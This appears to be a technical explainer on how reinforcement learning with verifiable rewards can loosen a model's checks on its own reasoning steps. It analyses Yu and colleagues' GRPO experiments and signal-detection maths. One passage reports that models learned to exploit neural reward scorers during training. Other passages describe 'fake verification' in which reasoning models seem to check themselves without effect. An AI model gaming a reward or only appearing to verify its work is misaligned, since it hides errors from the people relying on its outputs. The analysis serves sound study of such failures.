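# Why reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks can make a model's checks on its own actions more permissive

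## How a model checks its own steps, and how strictness is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The program compares a maths answer with a reference, checks a proof or runs code against tests, and training then makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to train reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

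A model that works in steps also judges them, keeping some and dropping others. A few experiments, mostly on small models, suggest that RLVR can make this judgment more permissive, so that the model keeps more wrong steps even as its share of right answers rises. This is hard to establish in a given case, because a model that accepts more of its own steps may simply be producing better ones.

### What the reward depends on

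The usual RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a model samples eight answers to one question and three of them are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0, so the group's average reward is 0.375. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.484. The result, called the advantage, is +1.29 for each correct answer and −0.77 for each wrong one. The update then makes the three correct answers more likely and the other five less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model.

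An answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. If all eight answers had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. If only one had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model writes a faulty step, checks it, declares it fine and later reaches the right result by another route, the mistaken "this is fine" gets +1.29. In a wrong answer where the model caught two slips and missed a third, both good catches get −0.77. Over many samples, checks that help should still be reinforced, since they turn up more often in correct answers. But the credit is indirect, and the reward doesn't measure whether a particular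 check was right.

Training can reward individual steps instead. *DeepSeekMath* reports that scoring each step with a second neural network worked better than scoring only the final answer. DeepSeek stopped using neural scorers on reasoning tasks for its later R1 models because it had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for R1-Zero, the first of these models, covers the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response, but places no constraint on the reasoning before the answer.

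The external checker, the program that computes the reward, also makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones. Researchers use the words "verifier", "false positive" and "false negative" both for such programs and for the model's judgment of itself, which can cause confusion. The external checker evaluates results during training, while the model judges its own work as it goes and continues to do so after training, when there is usually no external checker.

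### Four forms of the internal verifier

The internal verifier is whatever in the model judges a step or action the model has proposed and decides whether to accept it. Researchers have studied this function in four quite different forms.

An explicit label is the easiest form of self-check to score. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks (1 to 16 million parameters) to multiply integers and solve Sudoku. After each step, the network writes a tick or a cross. If it writes a cross, the problem stays in its previous state and the network tries again. A program can determine whether each step was correct, so the network's errors of judgment are easy to count.

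Large reasoning models mostly check themselves in prose. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written. Such a phrase shows that some re-check took place, but not what the verdict was or whether it changed anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses that found most of this behaviour was "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer. A rise in the count of "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model's checks have become either stricter or more permissive.

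Another form of self-checking is found in the hidden states, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probe performed well, although the models themselves made poor use of the information. A probe returns a score, so its strictness depends on the cut-off the experimenter picks.

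The last form of check is the decision to act or abstain. An agent with tools can call one, ask the user for more information or decline. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in 44 openly available models. The model's choice is itself the verdict, so a model with a loose check acts when no action is needed.

A finding about one of these forms need not hold for another. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the clearest reason. It compared six base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models answered poorly when asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, although probes on their hidden states separated the two kinds of text well. Post-training made the answers worse on average. When the models judged whether statements with and without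 negation were true, several base models answered badly and post-training repaired the answers, while probes were near-perfect throughout. Post-training can therefore make a model's stated verdicts better or worse while the relevant information remains in its hidden states. Neither task involved a model judging its own steps, and the training was not specifically RLVR, so the paper is more a reason for caution about generalizing from one form of check to another than evidence about RLVR.

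Results can also fail to carry over between tests of the same form of check. Dong and colleagues measured how readily models approve the use of a tool, and this did not consistently predict how the same models behaved on other benchmarks. When the researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant "go ahead", four of the 16 models turned out to be mainly favoring the word "No" rather than responding to the evidence. Strictness also depends on whose mistakes the model is judging. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

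### One hundred steps

The example below defines the terms for strictness with invented numbers. A model proposes 100 steps before training and 100 after. The last three rows show alternative outcomes of the training.

| Case | Correct steps proposed | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | All accepted | e− | e+ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 48 | 10 | 58 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
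| After: better steps | 80 | 64 | 5 | 69 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| After: lower threshold | 60 | 54 | 16 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| After: worse discrimination | 60 | 48 | 22 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.48 |

Planning accuracy, written μ, is the probability that a proposed step is correct before any checking. Before training it is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. False acceptance means that the internal verifier passes a wrong step. Its rate, e+, is taken among the wrong steps only: 10 of 40, or 0.25. False rejection means that the verifier refuses a correct step, and its rate, e−, is 12 of 60, or 0.20. (Yu and colleagues, whose symbols these are, write the definitions as if the rates were shares of all steps, which would make e+ 0.10 here. Their derivations use the rates as shares of wrong and of correct steps.) The overall acceptance rate combines all three quantities:

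acceptance rate = μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+

With the numbers from before training, that is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.58.

The remaining two terms come from signal detection theory, a framework long in use in psychology. It treats a judge as someone who receives some amount of evidence and says yes whenever the amount passes a cut-off. The acceptance threshold is that cut-off: how much evidence of correctness a step needs before the internal verifier passes it. Discrimination is how well the evidence separates correct steps from wrong ones, wherever the cut-off lies. Dong and colleagues call the two "criterion" and "sensitivity" and estimate them with standard formulas, which in the present notation read:

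d′ = z(1 − e−) − z(e+)

c = −½ [z(1 − e−) + z(e+)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater tendency to say yes. The sign of c depends on which response counts as a yes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) models an overseer whose task is to detect errors, so a more negative c there means a greater tendency to reject.

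The number of accepted steps rises from 58 to about 70 in all three outcomes in the table. In the "better steps" row, the verifier is unchanged but receives fewer wrong steps, so the share of errors among accepted steps falls from 17% to 7%. In the other two rows, the check is looser, and that share rises to 23% (lower threshold) and 31% (worse discrimination). Neither the acceptance rate alone nor a count of how often a model backtracks is enough to distinguish these cases.

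In this example, e+ alone is enough to rule out the harmless explanation, but telling the other two apart also requires e−. When the cut-off drops, the model accepts more steps of every kind, so false acceptance rises and false rejection falls. Yu and colleagues found the rates moving in those opposite directions after GRPO. When discrimination drops, false acceptance can rise without a fall in false rejection. The value of c alone is not enough either, because it is nearly the same in the last two rows although the cut-off moved in only one of them. The formula measures the cut-off from the midpoint between typical correct and typical wrong steps. If wrong steps start to look more like correct ones, that midpoint shifts, which changes c even though the cut-off stays put.

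A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference in threshold between models that discriminate about equally well. On a benchmark of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

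The threshold can also move with little change in discrimination. The same researchers raised a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of tool calls from 0.37 to 0.55 by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, while accuracy fell by about three points. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way, which shifted their thresholds with no significant change in discrimination. Ordinary training on correct answers changed both the threshold and discrimination. These experiments show that training can loosen a check without harming the ability behind it, but none of them used RLVR, so they leave open whether RLVR has this effect.

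A stricter threshold reduces errors only slightly when a model's ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models rate their own answers and then kept only the best-rated ones. On a set of science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was wrong on 27% of its answers when the top 80% were kept, and on 12% when the top half were kept. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the same change reduced the error rate only from 40% to 35%. The study therefore scores self-checking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which doesn't require a threshold.

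The table leaves out that discrimination depends on the steps as well as the verifier, and training changes the steps. If a model stops making its obvious mistakes, the ones that remain may be harder to spot, and e+ can go up even though the verifier has not changed. In a case Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a separate verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. To control for this, a study can have the model judge the same set of steps before and after training. Chen and colleagues do something close to this when they test their models on solutions by another model. But if models are more lenient toward their own errors, as *Verification Mirage* suggests, that test can miss part of the problem, so a careful study would report results on both a fixed set of steps and the model's own.

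### Tasks like the training tasks, and tasks unlike them

All these quantities can differ between tasks. In-distribution tasks are drawn the same way as the training tasks, though they need not be the same problems. Out-of-distribution tasks differ from the training tasks in difficulty, form or domain.

Yu and colleagues vary the difficulty of the problems. They trained their networks on multiplications in which the longer number had up to eight digits, and used nine or ten digits for the out-of-distribution test. For Sudoku, they trained on grids with fewer than 54 blanks and tested on grids with 54 to 62. A change of form would be a new type of puzzle, such as a number grid with different rules. A change of domain would be an unfamiliar software environment. For example, a model that has practised fixing bugs in code with a ready-made set of tests might have to work on a live system, where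 the commands are different and no test shows whether a step did damage.

For small networks trained from scratch, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tasks is exact because the experimenters wrote the training data. It is much less exact for large models. *DeepSeekMath* counts two collections of maths problems as in-domain, because its reinforcement learning used questions related to them, and every other benchmark as out-of-domain. But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of other mathematics. For such models, "out-of-distribution" can only mean different from the tasks rewarded during reinforcement learning, and that difference is a matter of degree.

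How well a probe works also depends on the tasks it was trained on. Using the hidden states of one 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe trained on one set of maths problems worked about as well on another set (an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.84 on the first). A probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.74 on the first set. A probe's score may therefore drop on new tasks even though the model still distinguishes correct from incorrect work.

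## The experiment in which reinforcement learning raised false acceptance

Yu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) made the most direct measurement of how RLVR changes a model's checks, using very small networks trained on multiplication and Sudoku. They counted how often the networks accepted wrong steps and rejected correct ones, before and after GRPO. On all but the easiest multiplication problems, the networks accepted more wrong steps after training, in one case 80% of them, and in most cases rejected fewer correct ones.

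### The tasks and the check

The networks are transformers, like large language models, but they have 1, 4 or 16 million parameters (1M, 4M and 16M below) and use a vocabulary of 128 tokens instead of natural language.

In the multiplication task, each step rewrites an expression of the form x × y + z, whose value should stay the same. To multiply 34 by 12, the network starts from 34 × 12 + 0. One step removes the 2 from 12 and adds 34 × 2 to the running total, which gives 34 × 10 + 68. The next step removes the 1 and gives 34 × 0 + 408, so the answer is 408. In Sudoku, each step fills some of the blank cells. The network receives only the current expression or grid, not the steps that led to it.

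Some networks label each step with a single tick or cross. Others label every elementary calculation or every cell of the grid, and one cross is enough to reject the step.

Besides plain retrying, the paper studies trace-back search, in which the network gets four attempts at each position. If it rejects all four, it also rejects the step that led there and returns to the earlier position. This can let it recover from a wrong early guess in a Sudoku.

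A multiplication step counts as correct if the new expression has the same value as the old one. For Sudoku, the program that produces the training labels checks whether the step left existing numbers unchanged and avoided duplicates in any row, column or box. A wrong guess is therefore labeled correct if it hasn't yet broken a rule.

### Four stages of training

The networks first learned to predict the text of worked examples, 32,000 for multiplication and 36,000 for Sudoku. Supervised training then taught them to produce the next step from the current position. In the third stage, the networks proposed steps, the program labelled them, and the networks learned to predict the labels. The last stage, GRPO, rewarded only correct final answers. Since the networks generate both the steps and the labels, GRPO adjusts both.

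The third stage helped the smaller networks even when they didn't use their checks. The 1M network without label training solved 2.0% of the harder familiar multiplications. After learning single labels, it solved 52.7% with the check switched off. The 16M network showed no such gain from single labels.

The final stage was almost pure outcome training, but it also used knowledge about individual steps. A program cut an attempt short once the network had made an error that ruled out a correct answer. According to the paper, this saved time and made only a marginal difference to final performance. Yu and colleagues also withheld credit from steps that the network had rejected. Its labels still received credit, but the network never earned a reward for an accurate label.

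### When checking helps

Yu and colleagues also calculate how accurate a check must be to be useful. They use a simplified model of a problem with n steps, in which one accepted mistake makes a correct answer impossible and the network can retry any number of times.

Each attempt at a step can end in three ways. The network proposes a correct step and accepts it with probability μ(1 − e−). It proposes a wrong step and accepts it with probability (1 − μ)e+. Otherwise it rejects the step and tries again, which happens with probability α:

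α = μe− + (1 − μ)(1 − e+)

The network might get a correct step through on the first attempt, or after one rejection, or after two, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives

success per step = μ(1 − e−) × (1 + α + α² + …) = μ(1 − e−) / (1 − α)

The denominator 1 − α is the overall acceptance rate, so

success per step = μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

This is the share of accepted steps that are correct. To solve a problem of n steps, the network must get all n right, so its accuracy is this share raised to the power n.

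Without checking, success per step is just μ. Checking therefore helps when the fraction is larger than μ. Dividing both sides by μ and multiplying out gives 1 − e− > μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+, which simplifies to 1 − e− > e+, or

e+ + e− < 1

This is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1. The condition is quite weak, because the network only has to accept correct steps more often than wrong ones. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues use μ = 0.8, e− = 0.3 and e+ = 0.2. Success per step is then 0.56 / 0.60, or about 93%. Over ten steps, accuracy is about 50%, compared with 11% for a network that doesn't check.

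By the second part of the theorem, trace-back search beats plain retrying on sufficiently long problems if the network rejects steps more often when it has already gone wrong than when it is still on track, and if it has more than 1/(1 − α) attempts at each position. Sudoku fits the first condition better than multiplication does, because a bad grid often contains a visible conflict, while an expression with a wrong running total looks no different from a correct one. Before GRPO, trace-back raised the 16M network's accuracy on the harder familiar Sudokus from 57.9% to 70.7% with detailed labels, but it gave no advantage in multiplication.

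The measured e+ must be the share of wrong steps that were accepted, as in the derivation. After GRPO, the 16M network with detailed labels got 86% of its steps right on the harder familiar multiplications, so accepted mistakes could make up at most 14% of all its steps, but the reported e+ is 25%.

### What happened after GRPO

Yu and colleagues split the familiar multiplications into easy problems, with up to five digits in the longer number, and hard ones, with six to eight. They tested the networks on both sets and on the longer out-of-distribution problems. A program counted checking errors only on a network's first attempt at each position, so that a network repeating one mistake would not distort the rates.

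The paper lists identical e+ values after GRPO for two networks, the 1M one with detailed labels and the 4M one with single labels, on all three levels, with and without trace-back. This is probably a copying error, so the table omits both networks and shows the other four, using plain retrying. All figures except d′ are percentages, before and after GRPO. The d′ values are not in the paper but are calculated from its error rates using the formula for discrimination.

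| Network and labels | Problems | e− | e+ | d′ | Planning accuracy μ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M, single | Hard | 37.6 → 20.0 | 3.8 → 20.3 | 2.1 → 1.7 | 81.2 → 80.3 | 44.6 → 44.0 |
| 1M, single | Out-of-distribution | 32.9 → 31.3 | 16.4 → 57.6 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 42.7 → 38.6 | 2.2 → 1.9 |
| 4M, detailed | Hard | 25.1 → 5.0 | 3.3 → 24.2 | 2.5 → 2.3 | 68.4 → 79.1 | 47.6 → 64.3 |
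| 4M, detailed | Out-of-distribution | 28.1 → 7.2 | 5.9 → 61.6 | 2.1 → 1.2 | 35.0 → 38.0 | 3.3 → 5.3 |
| 16M, single | Hard | 13.9 → 1.1 | 1.4 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 3.6 | 79.6 → 85.1 | 76.7 → 81.1 |
| 16M, single | Out-of-distribution | 86.4 → 39.3 | 1.3 → 80.3 | 1.1 → −0.6 | 75.2 → 44.8 | 1.3 → 1.8 |
| 16M, detailed | Hard | 7.0 → 3.1 | 2.5 → 25.2 | 3.4 → 2.5 | 80.0 → 85.9 | 76.4 → 77.8 |
| 16M, detailed | Out-of-distribution | 18.3 → 5.8 | 8.5 → 54.5 | 2.3 → 1.5 | 47.9 → 43.4 | 9.4 → 8.2 |

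In every row, false rejection (e−) falls and false acceptance (e+) rises, which Yu and colleagues call an "optimistic bias". Across both tasks, they found 25 cases in which e− fell by more than five points, and e+ rose in 20 of them. The five exceptions are all on easy problems, and 23 of the 25 cases come from multiplication.

On the hard problems, the changes in the table mostly look like the effect of a lower acceptance threshold. After GRPO, the 16M network with single labels separates right from wrong steps slightly better than before, but it accepts wrong steps more than six times as often. The 4M network's discrimination barely changes. The 16M network with detailed labels fits this description less well, because its d′ drops by almost a point.

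The networks' checks did improve on the easy problems. With single labels, the 16M network's e+ fell from 11.3% to 7.1% and its e− from 8.6% to 1.4%. Both rates also fell for the other three networks in the table. But nearly all their steps on these problems were correct, so e+ was measured on only a small fraction of the steps.

Final accuracy on hard problems rose for the 4M and 16M networks, although their checks had become looser. Much of the gain came from better steps, since the 16M network with detailed labels improved from 65.9% to 76.3% even with its check switched off. Switching the check on added 10.5 points before GRPO but only 1.5 afterwards. For the 16M network with single labels, the benefit fell from 11.5 points to 5.9. Some of this drop is expected, because a network that makes fewer mistakes gains less from checking.

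The retry formula doesn't predict the gain. For the 16M network with detailed labels on hard problems, the measured rates imply that success per step fell from 99.3% to 95.9%. With unlimited fresh attempts, final accuracy should therefore have dropped, but it rose slightly. In the experiment, a network has 64 steps to find an answer with its check on, then continues without checking. It can also get trapped at one position and repeat the same mistake, whereas the formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Yu and colleagues address this in an appendix, showing that checking needs a stricter guarantee if repeated attempts get worse. Their explanation for the optimistic bias also starts from the limited number of steps, since every false rejection uses one up.

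### Longer multiplications

False acceptance rose more on the out-of-distribution multiplications than on the hard familiar ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons that the paper's tables allow (three sizes, two kinds of label, with and without trace-back). Without the two networks that have the suspicious figures, this holds in all eight remaining comparisons. Yu and colleagues do not comment on this. They report only that GRPO improves accuracy on familiar problems and barely changes it on the longer ones.

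The size of the gap varies widely. In the 4M network, e+ rose by 21 points on hard problems and by 56 on longer ones. It rose most in the 16M network with single labels, from 1.3% to 80.3%, but it started low there mainly because the network accepted few steps of any kind. Before GRPO, the network rejected 86% of the correct steps on longer problems.

After GRPO, the same network accepted about 80% of its wrong steps and 61% of its correct ones. Its two error rates add up to more than 1, so by Theorem 1 its check should do more harm than good. A lower threshold alone can't produce this. All four networks in the table discriminate worse on the longer problems after GRPO, which suggests that more than the threshold changed there. The d′ formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong steps follows bell curves of equal spread, and two error rates per network aren't enough to test that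 assumption.

The looser checks did little visible damage to final accuracy on these problems, because the networks already got more than 90% of them wrong before GRPO. In the 4M network, accuracy rose by two points while false acceptance increased tenfold. The check therefore changed more on unfamiliar multiplications, without a larger loss of accuracy.

The paper reports no test on a fixed set of steps, so changes in the steps being judged may explain part of the rise in e+. On the hard problems, the 4M and 16M networks made fewer mistakes after training, which fits this explanation. It is less convincing for the longer problems, where planning accuracy rose only in the 4M network, by three points. Still, a network that accepts more steps also reaches different positions and so judges a different mix of steps.

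### Sudoku

The Sudoku results are less uniform. With detailed labels, the 4M network became stricter after GRPO. On the hard familiar puzzles (36 to 53 blanks), its e+ fell from 17.3% to 12.8% and its e− rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. The network had rejected almost no correct steps before GRPO, so a looser check could have helped very little. This fits Yu and colleagues' general observation that e+ tends to rise where e− was high to begin with.

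With single labels, false acceptance (e+) rose without much of a fall in false rejection (e−). On hard puzzles, the 4M network's e+ rose from 41.3% to 70.0% while its e− fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. The 16M network's e+ rose from 50.5% to 75.8% while its e− stayed at 4.3%. On easy puzzles, both error rates rose for the 16M network. These results fit poorly with Yu and colleagues' description of the effect of RL as mainly a trade of one kind of error for the other. Despite the rise in false acceptance, final accuracy on the hard puzzles improved by 7.5 points for the 4M network and 4.9 points for the 16M network.

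These two networks don't show the larger rise on unfamiliar problems either. On out-of-distribution puzzles, e+ rose from 78.5% to 85.4% in the 4M network and from 75.2% to 83.1% in the 16M one, much less than on the hard familiar puzzles. Both rates started close to the maximum, which limits how far they could rise, but the increase is also smaller in odds. With detailed labels, the 16M network instead shows a larger rise on unfamiliar puzzles (7.8 points) than on hard familiar ones (0.5 points). The evidence for a larger shift out of distribution is therefore consistent in multiplication but mixed in Sudoku.

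### When the network may skip the check

In the experiments described so far, the network had to label every step. Yu and colleagues also trained versions that could leave the detailed labels blank, by mixing in an equal number of examples with empty labels during the third stage. They then counted how often the network checked its steps.

GRPO made checking much more frequent in the 4M and 16M networks, especially on difficult multiplications, but only if training sampled steps with enough randomness. The 4M network learned to check frequently at a sampling temperature of 1.25, which makes less likely steps more common, but continued to check rarely at a temperature of 1. The 1M network didn't check much more after GRPO in either task. Yu and colleagues conclude that RL encourages checking when a network can find correct solutions by trying alternatives, and suggest that the flexibility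 of language gives large models more room to do so.

They then tested whether the accuracy of the check matters. During GRPO, they replaced the 4M network's labels with correct ones and added a controlled amount of error. In both runs, the labels marked 10% of wrong steps as correct. The network ended up checking 59.8% of its steps when the labels also marked 10% of correct steps as wrong, but it stopped checking altogether when they marked 40% of correct steps as wrong.

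This experiment is the clearest causal evidence in the paper because the experimenters set the error rates themselves. A network that gets too many false rejections learns to avoid them, and skipping the check has the same effect as accepting every step. But the experiment varied only the false rejection rate and measured only how often the network checked. The paper's tables of checking errors don't include the networks with optional labels, so it is unknown whether the networks that checked more often also became more lenient in their checks.

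### Would a language model behave the same way?

Yu and colleagues trained each network only once and give no error bars, because repeating the experiments would have taken several months. Individual figures could therefore change in a second run, but the multiplication results agree across sizes and label types, so chance is unlikely to explain their overall direction. The results also come from one algorithm. With PPO, an older RL method, the accuracy of self-checking networks often fell, and the paper doesn't report how their checking errors changed.

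The paper leaves open whether the findings apply to language models, and there appears to be no direct replication in a full-size one. Measuring both error rates is much harder in prose than in arithmetic, where a program can check each step.

Large models may also start RL from a different point than the small networks did. The small networks learned from accurate labels just before GRPO, and in multiplication their checks were strict when RL began. Large models often seem to be lenient already. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), they tend to accept wrong solutions when they judge their own work or that of models from the same family. In *Verification Mirage*, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer under review was wrong than when it was right. Neither result separates the effect of RL from other causes.

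One comparison suggests that a model can be lenient before post-training. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested two versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on research proposals that experts had rated. The base model recognized 19.0% of the weak proposals, and the instruction-tuned version 19.2%. The models were judging other people's ideas, not their own actions, and instruction tuning is not RLVR. But if a model already accepts most wrong steps, RLVR has less room to make it more lenient and may have few false rejections to remove.

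Results from other work on large models are mixed. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe "superficial self-reflection", where models fail to check their own outputs reliably, as a common problem under RLVR. To address it, they train the model to verify its answers while it learns to solve problems. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns of a similar drift toward leniency, but there the model's own verdicts supply the reward.

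*S2r* (2025), by contrast, reports that two versions of reinforcement learning strengthened a model's ability to verify and correct itself. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model first learned these skills from 3,100 examples. One version of reinforcement learning then rewarded final outcomes, and the other rewarded intermediate steps. The model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.6% over the whole procedure. But accuracy also rose in Yu and colleagues' larger networks while their checks became looser, so the Qwen model's higher accuracy alone doesn't establish that it let fewer mistakes through.

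## Why rewarding only the final answer can favour accepting steps

GRPO made the networks of Yu and colleagues more lenient when checking their own steps. The formula for success with unlimited retries implies that rewarding right answers should instead make the check stricter, because a model gains more by rejecting wrong steps than by accepting correct ones.

Write D for the overall acceptance rate, so that success per step is μ(1 − e−) / D. Lowering e− a little increases both the numerator and D. The net gain, per unit of e−, is

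μ(1 − μ)e+ / D²

Lowering e+ a little only shrinks D, and the gain per unit of e+ is

μ(1 − μ)(1 − e−) / D²

The gain from lowering e− divided by the gain from lowering e+ is e+/(1 − e−). This ratio is below 1 whenever e+ + e− < 1, which is true of any check better than chance. Before GRPO, the 4M network with detailed labels had an e+ of 3.3% and an e− of 25.1% on hard multiplications. The ratio was 0.044, so lowering e+ by one percentage point would have helped about 23 times as much as lowering e− by one point. GRPO nevertheless lowered e− by 20 points and raised e+ by 21.

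The conclusion holds even though moving a threshold doesn't trade the two errors one for one. Lowering the threshold slightly admits steps with weaker evidence than those the model already accepted, so a larger share of them are mistakes. Accepting them reduces the share of accepted steps that are correct, which is the success rate per step. If the model can retry without limit or penalty, the best policy is to reject almost everything and wait for a step that is almost certainly right.

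Training must therefore differ from the formula in a way that penalises rejection or makes the check less important. Limits on the number of attempts, a rising share of correct steps and weak credit for checking could each do this.

### Limited attempts

Suppose the model gets only one attempt at each step. If it proposes a wrong step, it fails whether it accepts or rejects that step. Its success rate per step is then μ(1 − e−), which doesn't depend on the false acceptance rate e+. Every false rejection throws away a step that would have worked, so the best check accepts everything.

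With up to m attempts, the sum behind the unlimited formula stops after m terms:

success per step = μ(1 − e−)(1 − α^m) / (1 − α)

α is again the probability that the model rejects an attempt. The table applies this to Yu and colleagues' illustrative values (μ = 0.8, e− = 0.3, e+ = 0.2), so its results are calculated rather than measured. The last two columns show how many percentage points success rises for each point taken off an error rate.

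| Attempts allowed | Success per step | Gain per point off e− | Gain per point off e+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 87.4% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 92.4% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 93.3% | 0.09 | 0.31 |

In this example, false rejections do more harm than false acceptances when the model has up to four attempts, and less harm when it has five or more. With one or two attempts, the model would do better without its check, since 80% of its steps are correct.

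This may be why a network stopped checking when its labels had an e− of 40% and an e+ of 10%. A check with these error rates is well worth having if retries are unlimited. But if 98% of proposed steps are correct, about the rate the 4M network with detailed labels reached on easy multiplications, the check beats no check only when the model has at least five attempts. If 68% are correct, close to that network's rate on hard problems, three attempts are enough.

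A model usually has one budget for a whole problem rather than a fixed number of attempts per step. Yu and colleagues show that a successful solution of n steps takes an average of n divided by the acceptance rate attempts. With the values in the table, ten steps take 16.7 attempts. Raising e− by 20 percentage points increases this to 22.7, while raising e+ by the same amount reduces it to 15.6. They conclude that a high e− is worse than a high e+ when the budget is limited, and they use this to explain the shift after GRPO.

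How much rejections hurt depends on how tight the limit on attempts is, and the limit here doesn't look tight. A familiar multiplication needs at most eight accepted steps if the network works through the digits of one number. On the hard ones, the 4M network with detailed labels accepted about 52% of its steps before GRPO, so about 15 attempts should have been enough on average, and the tests allowed 64. If training used a similar limit, rejections used up too few attempts on average to explain much.

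The network could use up a large part of the budget by repeatedly rejecting the same correct step. In the tests, it always gave the same label to the same step in the same position, so if it rejected a correct step once, it would never accept that step there. Labels were partly random during GRPO, but a network that wrongly rejects a step will probably tend to do so again.

The algorithm may also penalize rejections even when the model has budget left. The version of GRPO in the paper divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two correct answers have steps of similar length, each token in one that took 10 attempts gets 1.7 times as much weight as each token in one that took 17. This favors correct answers with few rejections, but it also softens the penalty on long wrong answers. The net effect on the check is therefore unclear, and the paper doesn't test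 it.

### When most steps are correct

A judge who knows that most cases are fine needs less evidence to pass the next one. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, separate this factor, the base rate, from the payoffs for each outcome and from how hard the two kinds of case are to tell apart. All three determine the best cut-off. The standard rule appears in *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, which applies it to decisions by monkeys. For a model judging its own steps, it becomes

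cut-off = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[((1 − μ)/μ) × (cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection)]

Zero on the scale is the evidence for a typical wrong step, so a typical correct step lies at d′. Subtracting d′/2 from the cut-off gives the value c used earlier, which is measured from the midpoint. The rule places the cut-off where accepting and rejecting a step have the same expected loss. For accepting, this is the loss from a false acceptance multiplied by the chance that the step is wrong. For rejecting, it is the loss from a false rejection multiplied by the chance that the step is correct.

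The same rule covers the two extremes. When retries are unlimited and carry no penalty, a false rejection does no harm, so the cut-off rises without limit. With only one attempt, the cut-off falls without limit because accepting a wrong step is no worse than rejecting it. Between these extremes, the effects of the base rate and of the penalties for errors add up, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes.

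The table shows the best cut-off for d′ = 2 when both kinds of error are weighted equally. The rule then maximizes the share of correct verdicts. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* works out this case. The last column compares the check with accepting everything, counting both kinds of error. The numbers are again illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

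| Planning accuracy μ | Best cut-off | False acceptance e+ | False rejection e− | Errors avoided per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 28% | 7.7% | 16.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 38% | 4.5% | 8.8 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | −0.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 1.0 |

The model distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones equally well in every row. As its steps improve, the best threshold falls and e+ more than doubles. The model still accepts fewer wrong steps, down from 8.5 to 3.4 in every 100 steps proposed, because it proposes far fewer wrong ones. Weighting false acceptance ten times as heavily as false rejection makes the check much stricter, but e+ still rises from 4% at μ = 0.70 to 25% at μ = 0.95.

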